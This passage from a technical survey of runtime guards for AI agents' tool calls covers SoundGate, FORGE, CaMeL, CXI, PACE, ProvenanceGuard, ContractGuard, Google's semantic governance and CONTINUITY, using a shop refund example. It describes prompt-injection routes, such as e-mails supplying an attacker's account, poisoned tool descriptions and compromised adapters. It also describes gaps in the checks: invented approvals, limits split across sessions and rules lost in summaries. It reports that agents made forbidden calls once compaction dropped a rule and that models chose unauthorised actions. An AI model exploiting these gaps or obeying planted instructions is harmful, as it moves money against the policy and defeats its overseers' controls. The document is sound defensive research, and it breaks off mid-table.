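In repeat runs of the failing tests, SoundGate prevented every violation on all six frameworks. It also stopped all the leaks in the 1,200 live runs. But the parallel effect waited in these tests because it was marked as needing approval. SoundGate holds the marked effects and lets the rest of the run continue, so if the shop marks only the refund, the e-mail still goes out. Developers using SoundGate must therefore decide for each effect whether it needs approval.

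The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats an action, and differ for two separate actions. If a developer computed it from the tool's arguments, SoundGate would refuse a legitimate second refund of 20 euros on the same order. SoundGate also can't recognise duplicates when the framework creates a new key for each attempt.

### How Khan checked SoundGate

Khan first verified a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision rules. He used Verus, a proof tool for Rust programs, to prove the four properties for requests that arrive one after another. For simultaneous requests, he used a model checker to explore every reachable state, about 75 million in total, for up to four runs with three effects each, and found no violation. A separate machine-checked proof extends the result to any number of runs and effects.

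These results apply to the model, but SoundGate is a Rust program. Khan therefore sent 12 million random operations to both and compared their responses and internal states after each one. He also compared them on all 14,580 possible transitions for two runs with two effects each. The tests found no difference, which is strong evidence that the program and model agree but, as Khan points out, not a proof. Another tool, Loom, ran the Rust code through the possible orderings of two competing threads.

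The work uncovered two errors, both since fixed. In one, a tool could resubmit a held effect without marking it as needing approval. SoundGate released it, and a later approval released it a second time. In the other, SoundGate recorded a late rejection for an effect it had already released, so its records contradicted each other.

To test whether the checks would detect faulty code, Khan planted five errors in SoundGate. The comparison with the model caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which shows up only when a decision and a cancellation arrive at the same moment. The trusted computing base still includes the Rust compiler and its standard library, the network code and the operating system.

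### Speed and limits

SoundGate adds little delay. A request from a Python program took a median of 53 microseconds when SoundGate kept its records in memory. When it saved each decision to disk before answering, so that decisions would survive a crash, the median was about 7 to 11 milliseconds. In that mode it handled about 12,000 requests per second from 128 simultaneous clients, but only 124 per second from a single client.

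Khan also compared τ-bench episodes with and without SoundGate, 20 of each. SoundGate released all 20 legitimate writes, with a median overhead of 1.1 milliseconds. A program approved each write immediately, so this figure doesn't include the delay a human reviewer would add.

SoundGate does not quite provide the fourth clause. It refuses requests that arrive after a cancellation, but like AID-Guard with an outside provider, it can't recall an effect it has already released. A released effect can also be lost. If the tool crashes before it contacts the provider, SoundGate will refuse the retry as a duplicate, and the refund never happens unless someone intervenes.

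Khan excludes several other goals. SoundGate doesn't detect malicious instructions or judge the manager's decisions, and it doesn't by itself confine a malicious tool that acts through shared files or memory. It also can't undo the first part of an action when a person rejects the second. For example, if a shop has reserved money on a card and a person rejects the charge, SoundGate can't undo the reservation. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will decide on a held effect, but a developer can add a timer that rejects the effect after a set period, and Khan tested one.

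### When other agents have used the result

Stopping one run may not be enough if other agents have already read its output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a smart home where a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty lamp schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. Blocking the planner's output at that point didn't prevent any faulty commands, and the assistant sent 13 more on average. Stopping the assistant's whole team prevented those commands, but users no longer got any answers.

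Their system, Airlock, records which agent has read which data, so it can trace the faulty schedule and hold only the actions that depend on it. After the alert, it blocked all the faulty lamp commands while an unrelated agent kept controlling two other devices. In its milder mode, it withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, and the assistant kept answering users, though mostly from the faulty data. Airlock needs an alert that correctly identifies the source of the fault, and it can't reverse earlier effects. In runs without containment, a median of seven faulty commands had reached the lamp before the alert.

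## Where the values in a tool call came from

A monitor can record where the arguments of a single tool call came from, just as Airlock records which agent has read which data. Suppose a customer e-mails to ask for 40 euros back for her kettle, says her card has expired, and gives the number of another account. If the agent copies that number into `refund`, the check compares it with the card on file and returns "deny".

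Comparing values is not always enough. Suppose the agent is also allowed to update customer records. It saves the new number as the customer's payment details and then requests a refund to the account on file. The two numbers now match, but both came from the e-mail. Detecting this requires the number's *provenance*, a record of where it came from and the steps by which it reached the tool call.

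### Values, instructions and authority

The provenance of a tool call has three parts:

- **Value.** Where did the digits of the account number come from?
- **Instruction.** What led the agent to request a refund, and to choose this account?
- **Authority.** Who was entitled to decide where the money goes?

A value and the decision to use it can come from different sources. If the customer record lists two cards and the sender of the e-mail asks for the older one, the digits come from the record but the choice comes from the e-mail. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, distinguishes the provenance of bytes from the provenance of influence and argues that a check must follow influence. In either case, the shop's rules give the authority to the customer record, so the e-mail can report an account number but can't authorise a payment to it.

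A record of what influenced a call doesn't show that the call was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates *execution provenance*, a graph of what happened in a run and what influenced what, from *evidence tracing*, which records what supports a claim or an action. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Software can record that an agent read an e-mail before it requested a refund, but a person or model has to judge whether the e-mail justifies the refund, and that judgement can be wrong.

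### Why labels don't survive the model

In an ordinary program, a monitor can label each value and pass the labels along at every operation, so the sum of two amounts carries the labels of both. A language model reads e-mails, records and instructions as one text and generates its output from all of it, so the monitor has no such operations to follow. When the model writes an account number, the log doesn't show which input the number came from. Labels can also get lost when one program passes data to another.

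Developers therefore approximate by treating everything the model has read as an influence on the call, keeping untrusted text away from the steps that make decisions, or comparing the call's arguments with values whose source they know.

### FORGE's graph of influences

FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, maintains a graph of messages, tool calls, results and approvals, with an edge from each event to the later events that may depend on it. It cautiously treats each message from the model as dependent on every message in the history the model received. Unnecessary edges can cause the monitor to block harmless actions, while a missing edge can hide an influence from the policy.

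Developers write the policy in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second line refers to itself, so it follows chains of any length, such as one from an e-mail through a customer record to a refund. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted input and secret data. If the rules derive both "allow" and "deny", "deny" wins.

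The graph also lets a policy check approvals. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a multi-agent system that looks for drug side effects. Their rule allows a query to the US drug regulator's database only if it depends on an approval from the same agent session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The mean runtime rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because blocked agents had to obtain approval and try again.

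A rule against all tainted refunds would be useless to the shop. If the shop treats customers' e-mails as untrusted, every refund requested by e-mail is tainted, including refunds to the right card.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of such broad rules on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They ran each of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones five times per configuration. One policy, taken from an earlier system, FIDES, forbids consequential calls once the context contains untrusted content. Their own provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect and whether its target came from a permitted source. In every configuration shown here, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

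| Configuration | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.93 s |
| With the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.18 s |
| With the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.70 s |

Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy. It still failed about a quarter of the tasks that it completed without that policy. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked the calls. Excluding those, the attack success rates fall to 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

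Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. On τ²-bench, Palumbo and colleagues translated the written policies into Datalog, including rules that track an order's original payment method across several calls. The average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The monitor's median decision time was under one millisecond.

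### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the plan. It derives a program from the user's trusted request and then runs it. For the shop, the program might be "find the order number in the e-mail, look up the card for that order, refund the price". The e-mail can supply the order number, but it can't add a step or change which account receives the money.

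The drawback is that an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. For *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL with three models. With CaMeL, the agents completed 35% to 60% of their tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 63% to 76% without a defence. They completed almost none of the open-ended tasks on AgentDyn. The most effective type of attack on AgentDojo still succeeded in 0.3% to 36% of attempts, depending on the model. These figures may understate what CaMeL can do, because Li, Wang and colleagues developed a competing system and had to adapt CaMeL to their own set-up.

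### Authority for each field

Context-to-Execution Integrity, or CXI, lets a model read untrusted text but limits which parts of a call the text can determine. A policy assigns every field of a tool to a class. For the refund tool, it could look like this:

| Part of the call | What the e-mail may contribute |
|---|---|
| `order` | A number, once trusted code has confirmed that the order belongs to the customer who has logged in |
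| `amount` | Nothing, since the amount comes from the order record |
| `account` | Nothing, since the account comes from the customer record |
| A comment for the staff | Any text, which has no authority |
| The decision to pay or try again | Nothing, since it needs a separate permission |

The order number is an example of a *typed release*, a checked value that may fill one particular field. With *W* for text that outsiders can write, *D* for a typed release and *X* for a protected field, the rule is

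*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*.

Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a log from an automated software test. The log may supply the path of the file that failed, but the word "approved" in the log can't fill the approval field. If the agent copies the log into a comment and a second agent reads it, the text is untrusted for the second agent too.

An *action manifest* contains digital fingerprints of a call's exact action, the evidence for each protected field, the authorised effect and the permission to act. It also names the user the agent is acting for and the versions of the policy and the data. Changing any of these produces a different manifest, and the gate refuses the call. An order number that trusted code has checked for one refund therefore can't justify a different refund. For text that a tool interprets, such as a code patch or a database command, the manifest specifies the resulting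 change, because the same patch can have different effects on different versions of a program.

CXI addresses the mixing of inputs by controlling what the model can read when it fills a protected field. With an open-weight model, which developers can run themselves, the reference design generates each protected field separately. The prompt for the account field contains trusted facts and any release valid for that field, but not the e-mail. With a model that runs on a provider's servers, one component reads the e-mail and extracts typed facts, and another fills the protected fields without seeing the e-mail. The developer controls what each component receives but can't verify how the provider's system processes it.

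Santos-Grueiro tested the gate on 400 coding tasks. No call ran with an unauthorised field, effect or permission, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 tasks, 73 failed because the gate's software could not parse the model's output and 61 because no authorisation covered the effect. In the remaining 35, the agent's authorised action ran but didn't solve the task. Models also fail coding tasks without a gate, so not all 169 failures can be attributed to CXI. In 720 AgentDojo runs under six conditions, agents completed 199 tasks safely, and all 204 actions the gate admitted were authorised.

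"Unauthorised" here means contrary to the policy, so a harmful patch doesn't count as a violation if the trusted code that checks patches accepts it. Models sometimes propose calls that the policy forbids. In an adversarial test, open-weight models that had to choose between an authorised and an unauthorised action chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 cases. Stating the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67. Checking only the format of calls didn't help, because every unauthorised action in a separate set of 192 cases had the correct format.

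Hiding text from an open-weight model took a median of 0.16 milliseconds of computation per case, far less time than running the model takes. With hosted models, AgentDojo requests took about 9 to 15 seconds when reading and writing were separated. Writing the policy also takes work, since the evaluated policies cover 24 tools with 149 fields, 85 of them protected. An initial audit found 18 problems, including approvals expressed in ordinary language and tool inputs that nobody had marked as able to cause effects.

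### PACE's four phases

PACE compares the values in a call with values from known sources and separately checks whether the user's request authorises the effects. Suppose the shop treats e-mails as untrusted but trusts a refund form that the customer submits after logging in. From the form, the shop derives a permission to refund up to 40 euros for this order to the card on file. PACE handles the agent's call in four phases:

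1. **Propose.** PACE freezes the call so that nobody can change its arguments. It looks up each argument among the values it has recorded in this run and adds the call to a graph, with edges from the arguments to the refund and from the refund to the payment. It also lists the effects the call would have.
2. **Cut and certify.** One check looks for paths in the graph from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect and proposes edges to cut. Another checks the listed effects against the permission, including its budget and expiry.
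3. **Enforce.** PACE allows, changes or blocks the call before the tool runs.
4. **Finalize.** It records the outcome and gives each returned value an origin. If the tool has written to a record, the new version inherits the origins of the data that went into it.

The last rule covers the account number that the agent saved in the customer record. When the agent later reads it back, PACE still treats it as coming from the e-mail. This works only if PACE recognises the number. A value that the model has rewritten or assembled from parts may match nothing, in which case the graph contains no path to it. PACE also compares arguments with registered secrets in several standard encodings. It can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased or translated, and short values can match harmless text by coincidence.

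The cut is simpler than it sounds, because PACE can't change anything that has already happened. Let *e* be the edge from the refund to the payment and *A* the edges from suspect arguments to the refund. Every path from a suspect source passes through an edge in *A* and then through *e*. PACE must therefore cut either *e*, which blocks the payment, or all of *A*, which removes the suspect arguments' influence. The cost of the cheapest cut is

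min{cost(*e*), cost(*A*)}.

Removing an argument counts as a cut only if the developer can declare that the call did not depend on it. Developers rarely know this about a call that a model chose, so PACE usually blocks.

### What PACE certifies and what its tests used

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for each check's certificate. The path certificate shows that once PACE has made the cut, the graph contains no path from an untrusted or secret source to the unsafe effect. The effect certificate shows that the permission covers every listed effect. These guarantees apply to the real world only if the graph, the list of effects and the labels are complete. A separate verifier recomputes the certificates, but it uses the same graph-building code and labels as the program that produced them, so it would not detect that program's omissions.

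All of the PACE experiments used PACE-P, which is more permissive than the certified version, PACE-C. In the shop's case, a refund to the account from the e-mail fails both checks. The permission covers a refund to the card on file, but the path check blocks it because it uses an order number from the e-mail. PACE-C refuses this refund, while PACE-P restores it because it passes the effect check. A restored call has no cut, so the path certificate no longer describes what happened. PACE-P can also repair a call without checking the repaired version, and it can release certain unauthorised actions if they are reversible and have no outside effect.

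Li and colleagues ran one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, on 1,167 cases with parts of PACE switched off. The results show why they allowed exceptions:

| Configuration | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
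| Complete PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone stopped the attacks by blocking almost everything, while the effect check gave nearly the same protection and preserved far more tasks. On AgentDyn, PACE proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, but it never carried out a cut milder than blocking. The protection therefore comes mostly from comparing effects with permissions, and the experiments provide little evidence of how useful the path guarantee would be in practice.

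In the main experiments, Li and colleagues compared PACE-P with other defences on eight benchmarks and three models. PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 48–100% to 0–8.1%. Its worst result was on InjecAgent, another benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks on a GPT model succeeded.

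Agents' task scores fell by at most 2.92 percentage points on the full benchmarks, whereas the AgentDyn score halved in the smaller study. When the attacker adapted to the defence, none of 30 attempts to exceed the permission succeeded with PACE, compared with 21 without it. With only 30 cases, the true success rate could be as high as 11.4%. PACE's checks use no language model, and the time to find the cut grows linearly with the size of the graph.

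### Asking a model for the justification

Some mistakes have nothing to do with untrusted text. A user asks an agent to request 30 dollars from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel 30 dollars instead. The name and amount both come from the user, so a rule about sources might find nothing wrong. In July 2026, She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, proposed ProvenanceGuard, in which a language model looks for evidence that justifies the call. It proceeds in three stages:

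1. Does the tool serve the user's request?
2. Do the arguments follow from the request or from earlier results, and do they suit the task?
3. Is this the only reasonable interpretation of the request?

If a user asks the agent to "handle" her parking tickets, a call to pay them fails at the third stage, because she may only have wanted a list. The guard can then block the call and ask her what she meant.

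She and colleagues define each stage through relations that the model has to establish. For tool *t*, request *q* and the set of tool descriptions *D*, the first condition is

∃ *d* ∈ *D*, ∃ *s*: SpecifiedBy(*t*, *d*) ∧ ContributeTo(*s*, *q*) ∧ RelevantTo(*d*, *s*).

This means that the tool has a description *d*, some step *s* would advance the request, and the described tool suits that step. In Daniel's case, the payment tool's description supports the step "send money", which doesn't advance a request to receive money. The notation makes the reasoning easier to audit, but a model still evaluates whether each relation holds.

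She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a model that judged calls directly, testing each method with 11 models. On runs with unjustified actions, the direct judge's error rate was 44.3% on Agent-SafetyBench and 32.4% on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks. ProvenanceGuard's error rates were 2.1% and 18.7%. It intervened in 13.0% of successful WorkBench runs, compared with 31.2% for the direct judge. ProvenanceGuard's extra stages require more computation, which She and colleagues suggest limiting by using smaller models and faster infrastructure.

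The guard was designed for honest misunderstandings, not for attackers who supply the evidence themselves. For example, a model can easily trace the account number to the customer's e-mail and find a reason there for using it, but the shop's rule still gives the e-mail no authority over the account.

### When the tool descriptions are false

All of these systems depend on information about the tools. PACE needs a correct list of each tool's effects, CXI needs information about which fields can cause effects, and ProvenanceGuard treats a tool's description as evidence. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, June 2026) examines what happens when such information is false.

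Risk-Aware Causal Gating hides unnecessary tools from the model. Each tool has a *contract* that specifies what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate plans the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the model only the next one. It shows a high-risk tool only if the agent has the required authorisation. If a customer asks about opening hours, the refund tool stays hidden, so the model can't call it even if it obeys a planted instruction.

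A false contract can defeat this without influencing the model. Iyer and Babu found that declaring a dangerous tool harmless is not enough on its own, because the gate first checks whether the tool helps reach the goal. A false claim about what the tool needs and produces is more serious, because it can make the tool appear to be the quickest way to reach that goal. Making the gate more risk-averse doesn't prevent this. The gate's safety therefore depends more on the declared effects than on the risk label.

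Their defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks:

- It rejects contracts without a trusted signature and uses a trusted reference copy instead, or removes the tool if there is no such copy.
- It compares signed contracts with the reference copy and restores any field that differs.
- When a tool runs, it compares the results with the declared effects and discards any that the contract doesn't mention.

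Iyer and Babu tested the checks in a simulation with an agent that obeys every planted instruction. An attacker who could try every possible change to the simulation's contracts defeated each partial version of the defence, but not all three checks together. The complete defence didn't reduce task success or increase token use when the contracts were honest. It also stopped attacks that had succeeded against six hosted models without it.

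These results depend on the reference copy being correct, so someone must verify it before the agent uses the tool. Li and colleagues show that reviewing the code may not be enough. Two e-mail tools can have identical code, while one tool's description contains an instruction to use a fixed template and the other's contains an instruction to copy a password into the message.

Discarding undeclared results is also a form of post-action denial, so it can't stop a tool declared as only looking up refunds from paying one. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their simulation doesn't capture irreversible effects. Keeping the provider's key in the refund service would prevent this payment, regardless of the tool's contract.

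## Whether the checker sees all the facts it needs

Suppose the tool contracts are accurate, only the refund service holds the provider's key, and the order number, amount and account of a refund all come from the right records. The check can still return the wrong verdict if it lacks *completeness of context*, for example if its input omits the 70 euros the customer received this morning.

The facts a checker needs depend on the policy. To enforce a rule that no single refund may exceed 100 euros, it needs only the amount in the call. The shop's rule limits the day's total, so the checker also needs the sum of that day's earlier refunds. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between a cap on each transfer, which a check can enforce from the request alone, and a team budget, which requires the check to read what the team has already spent.

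### Two situations that look identical

Write *s* for a situation, meaning the proposed call and everything else that is true at that moment. Let *o*(*s*) be what the checker receives and *v*(*s*) the verdict that the policy requires. The context is complete for this policy if, for all situations *s* and *s*′,

*o*(*s*) = *o*(*s*′) implies *v*(*s*) = *v*(*s*′).

Now suppose a check receives only the customer's number and the amount, 40 euros. In situation *s* she has already received 30 euros today, so the right verdict is "allow". In *s*′ she has received 70, so it is "deny". No rule can be right in both:

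1. The check's verdict is a function *d* of what it receives, and *o*(*s*) = *o*(*s*′), so *d*(*o*(*s*)) = *d*(*o*(*s*′)).
2. But *v*(*s*) ≠ *v*(*s*′), so this verdict is wrong in at least one of the two situations.

The proof assumes nothing about *d*, so using a cleverer program or a larger model doesn't help. Randomizing the check doesn't help either, because a check that allows the refund with probability *p* is wrong with probability 1 − *p* in *s* and *p* in *s*′, and one of these is at least a half. Ray's limit on fallible judges is the statistical counterpart of this argument.

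*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proves the same result for a chain of components in which one omits a field that a later one needs. The later component has two safe options. It can refuse in both situations, which keeps the shop within its limit but denies some customers money they are owed, or it can recover the missing field from a source it can authenticate.

Developers can apply the argument before writing any code. For each rule, they look for two situations that require different verdicts but give the check the same input. If they find such a pair, they have to supply the check with another fact or change the rule.

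### How facts go missing

The table lists five kinds of fact that a policy for the shop might need.

| Fact | Rule that needs it | How the check can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The agent pays a refund only if the customer asked for one | The harness shortens or summarises the conversation |
| Earlier calls and results | A customer receives at most 100 euros a day | The earlier refund happened in another session |
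| Current backend state | The money goes to the card on file | The check uses a copy from before the card changed |
| Activity of sub-agents | The limit covers refunds by all the shop's agents | One agent receives only a summary of another's work |
| Policy version | The shop has lowered the limit to 80 euros | The update reached only some of the checks |

A checker may need earlier results even for simple requests. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine with a memory, uses the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. The policy can't specify the recipient and amount in advance, because the agent learns them only when it reads the list of transactions. A policy that can refer to earlier results can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow only a payment whose recipient and amount match a sender and an amount on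 that list. Checks on the history of calls work only when the monitor observes those calls, as the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes.

A monitor may see only one session. Databricks describes policies in its Omnigent software that keep variables about a session, so a policy can permit one e-mail to a customer but flag thousands. If the shop kept its refund total this way, the total would start at zero in every new chat, and a customer with two chats could receive 200 euros. According to *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Omnigent also offers budgets that add up a user's spending over a day.

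Stored results can also go out of date. *LedgerAgent* (2026) observes that agents often fetch the right records but later act on stale, missing or wrongly reconstructed information. It therefore stores successful tool results in a structured ledger and checks each consequential call against it. This prevents the model from misremembering a card number. But the ledger contains only what the agent has looked up, so if the customer changes her card after the lookup, the check uses the old one. A check like LEANGUARD's, which reads the shop's backend, avoids this if its snapshot is recent enough.

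When one agent delegates work to another, much of the detail can be lost. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the task to C. A may be unable to monitor C directly and receives only a report from B, for instance that the subtask is complete, with a quality score and the computing time used. If the shop's check received only a similar report that C "resolved three complaints", it could not determine how much money C paid out. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) leaves open which parts of a sub-agent's history should count towards the state of the agent that called it.

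One way to get the facts is to collect them where the calls happen. The gateway in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attaches the delegation to every tool call, so an operator can find all actions under that delegation without guessing from their timing. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps the history at the enforcement layer and doesn't base deterministic decisions on an agent's unsupported claims about where a value came from.

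The rules are also facts that the checker needs. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes three teams that maintain separate checks for a gateway, an agent and its tools. Someone changes a threshold, and the change reaches two of the checks but not the third. The paper proposes generating all three from one source file. The shop would still have to confirm that each running check had loaded the new version.

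### What summaries leave out

Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so harnesses use *compaction*, replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary that the model usually writes itself. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what these summaries omit. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: they could not copy the original, derive their version from it or use the internet. On average, about one of these rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

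The agents' scores barely fell because they could reread their work from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real programming sessions, summaries left out instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they left out descriptions of what to build.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how compaction affects tool calls. He gave seven models a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that broke the rule. No model made the forbidden call when the whole conversation was available, but after compaction they made it in 30% of episodes. For 81 of the compacted episodes, three other models judged whether the rule had survived. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where it was judged to have survived, and in 40% of the 63 where it was judged missing.

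The missing rule, not the length of the text, caused the forbidden calls. One model made the forbidden call in 60% of cases when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he restored the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports unsafe outcomes in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the constraints and in 0% when it kept them. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so his 30% may be higher than the rate in a harness that allows longer ones.

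These experiments measured agents, not separate checkers. A refund service that stores its limit in its own code is unaffected. But a checker that reads the conversation has the same problem if the customer's request, or her instruction not to use her old card, is missing from the summary. Chen's results suggest copying the rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Rules in the system prompt survived without this step.

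### Google's semantic governance policies

As of November 2026, Google offers a preview of *semantic governance policies*, which let a company write rules for its agents in plain English. A language model then judges every tool call against them. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the process:

1. The agent's model responds with a proposed tool call.
2. A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts the response and retrieves the rules for this agent.
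3. The gateway sends the call, the rules and the chat history to a policy engine. There, the judge decides whether the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the rules.
4. If the call fails either test, the engine removes it from the response and gives the agent a reason for the denial.

The judge receives the user's current prompt, the rules, the list of available tools, the chat history and the proposed calls. Google's list of inputs doesn't include a lookup in the company's own databases. The judge can still check one of Google's sample rules, which forbids automated refunds above $75, because the call includes the amount.

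Other rules depend on facts from elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* gives the example of a finance agent that may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses until the earnings release. Whether the agent may e-mail them to an investor therefore depends on the release date. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat advises companies to put such facts in the agent's system instructions, because the judge decides only from the conversation, the instructions and the policies. Someone has to update the instructions whenever the date changes.

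This would not work for the shop's daily limit, because the total changes with every refund. Even if the shop made the agent look up the total before each refund, which would put the figure in the chat history, another run might pay the same customer after the lookup, and the judge can't reserve an amount.

The judge also can't confirm what a user claims. A rule in Google Cloud's *Best practices* forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. A user writes that her manager has approved a budget of $50,000, and the engine allows the campaign because the conversation documents an approval. A user who invented the approval could write the same sentence, giving the judge the same input. The company would have to fetch the approval from the manager's own account to tell a real approval from an invented one.

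Another sample rule in the same guide allows at most $50 in credit per interaction. The judge can apply this limit within one conversation, but a customer who starts three conversations could receive $150. The rule also forbids credit for a late delivery if the order is less than five days old. The credit tool's parameters are the account, the amount and the reason, so the judge can check this condition only if the order date appears elsewhere in its input.

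Some information never reaches the judge because of technical limits. Google cuts off each parameter's description after 300 characters. If the shop's description of `amount` gave the unit, cents, only after that point, the judge would not receive it and might misread the amount by a factor of 100.

The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it generates them. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed model call returns either no verdict or an error, and developers should turn streaming off. The engine also evaluates only policies created in its own cloud project.

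Google recommends using these policies alongside other controls, partly because the judge's verdicts can vary. Its demonstration of a refund agent uses fixed rules for amounts. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes how a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000, and how a gateway outside the model can block the payment by enforcing a transaction limit.

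### A payment that changes after approval

When a request passes through several components, each with its own security check, a fact available at the first check can be missing at the last. Zheng and Yang study this problem and built CONTINUITY to show how such checks can work together.

In their example, a policy gateway approves a transfer to a merchant that the request identifies by an alias. An *adapter*, a component that translates requests into another format, must then replace the alias with a bank account. A compromised adapter inserts the attacker's account and signs the result.

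Three common checks would accept this request. The signature is valid because the adapter did produce the request. The request passes a list of permitted tools because the operation is still a transfer. A single-use permit issued after the translation would authorise exactly the attacker's payment. None of these checks receives evidence that the account belongs to the approved merchant.

CONTINUITY requires a *transformation witness* for the change, a statement signed by a trusted directory that this alias stands for this account. Write *v* for the value before the change, *v*′ for the value after it and *w* for the witness. A separate verifier tests whether

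*v* = *w*.alias and *v*′ = *w*.resolved.

The adapter can't forge the directory's signature, so it can't justify a payment to the attacker's account. But if the directory contains the wrong account, the verifier will accept the payment.

Zheng and Yang name four ways in which the context of a request can degrade between components:

- **Truncation.** A component leaves out a field, such as the day's refund total.
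- **Amplification.** A component adds authority that nobody granted, for example by turning permission to refund one order into permission to refund any order.
- **Rebinding.** A component attaches an approval to something else, such as another customer's refund.
- **Staleness or replay.** A component uses an approval after it has expired, or uses a single-use approval twice.

### A contract for each component

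To prevent these failures, CONTINUITY gives each component *i* an *assume-guarantee contract*,

*C*ᵢ = (*A*ᵢ, *G*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ).

*A*ᵢ contains what the component assumes about its input, and *G*ᵢ what it guarantees about its output if those assumptions hold. *P*ᵢ lists the fields the component must leave unchanged. *M*ᵢ lists the changes the component may make and the relation that the old and new values must satisfy, such as the one between alias and account.

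The prototype has three components. The memory component guarantees that it has preserved the context. The policy gateway assumes this and guarantees that the action complies with the current policy. The adapter assumes the gateway's guarantee and guarantees that the action is in its final form. Each component signs a receipt for its input and output. The verifier recomputes which fields changed and accepts a guarantee only after the whole step has passed. If the memory component drops the origin of a payment amount, the gateway's assumption fails and the payment stops.

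After the last step, the verifier issues a single-use permit for the exact action. The component that carries out the action checks the permit again, along with the current policy and whether any approvals have been withdrawn.

Zheng and Yang prove that every effect then has an unbroken chain of evidence back to an authorised permission, even if the model is hostile. The theorem has seven conditions:

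1. The request starts from a permission that a trusted issuer has signed.
2. Earlier guarantees satisfy each component's assumptions.
3. Every changed security field has a valid justification.
4. Authority grows only through a new signed permission, and untrusted values need a separate release.
5. The permit and the final component refer to the same action.
6. The final component rechecks the current state just before the effect.
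7. No other route to the effect exists.

The chain preserves the facts that enter it but can't show whether one was missing from the start. If nobody includes the day's refund total in the first record or makes the final component look it up, the shop can still pay out 110 euros even if every component fulfils its contract. CONTINUITY has a signed list of the text that the planning model received, but the verifier can't check whether the list is complete, so the surrounding software has to ensure that it is.

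### CONTINUITY's tests

Zheng and Yang wrote 32 classes of fault, each of which breaks one or more of these requirements.

| Family | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting permission | 4 | An action exceeds a limit in the original permission |
| Origin of values | 7 | A component drops the record of a value's source |
| Identity of components | 3 | A component signs for a stage assigned to another |
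| Authority and policy | 5 | A component reverts to an older policy |
| Content of the action | 4 | A component changes the destination |
| Permitted changes | 3 | A resolved alias has no witness |
| State at the final check | 3 | Someone withdraws the permission after the permit is issued |
| Repetition and other routes | 3 | A retry causes the effect a second time |

They built each fault into simulated e-mail, payment, software deployment and delegation tasks, making 128 combinations. With 20 variations of each, this made 2,560 attacks, which they ran against seven configurations.

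| Configuration | Attacks that caused harm | Combinations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0 |
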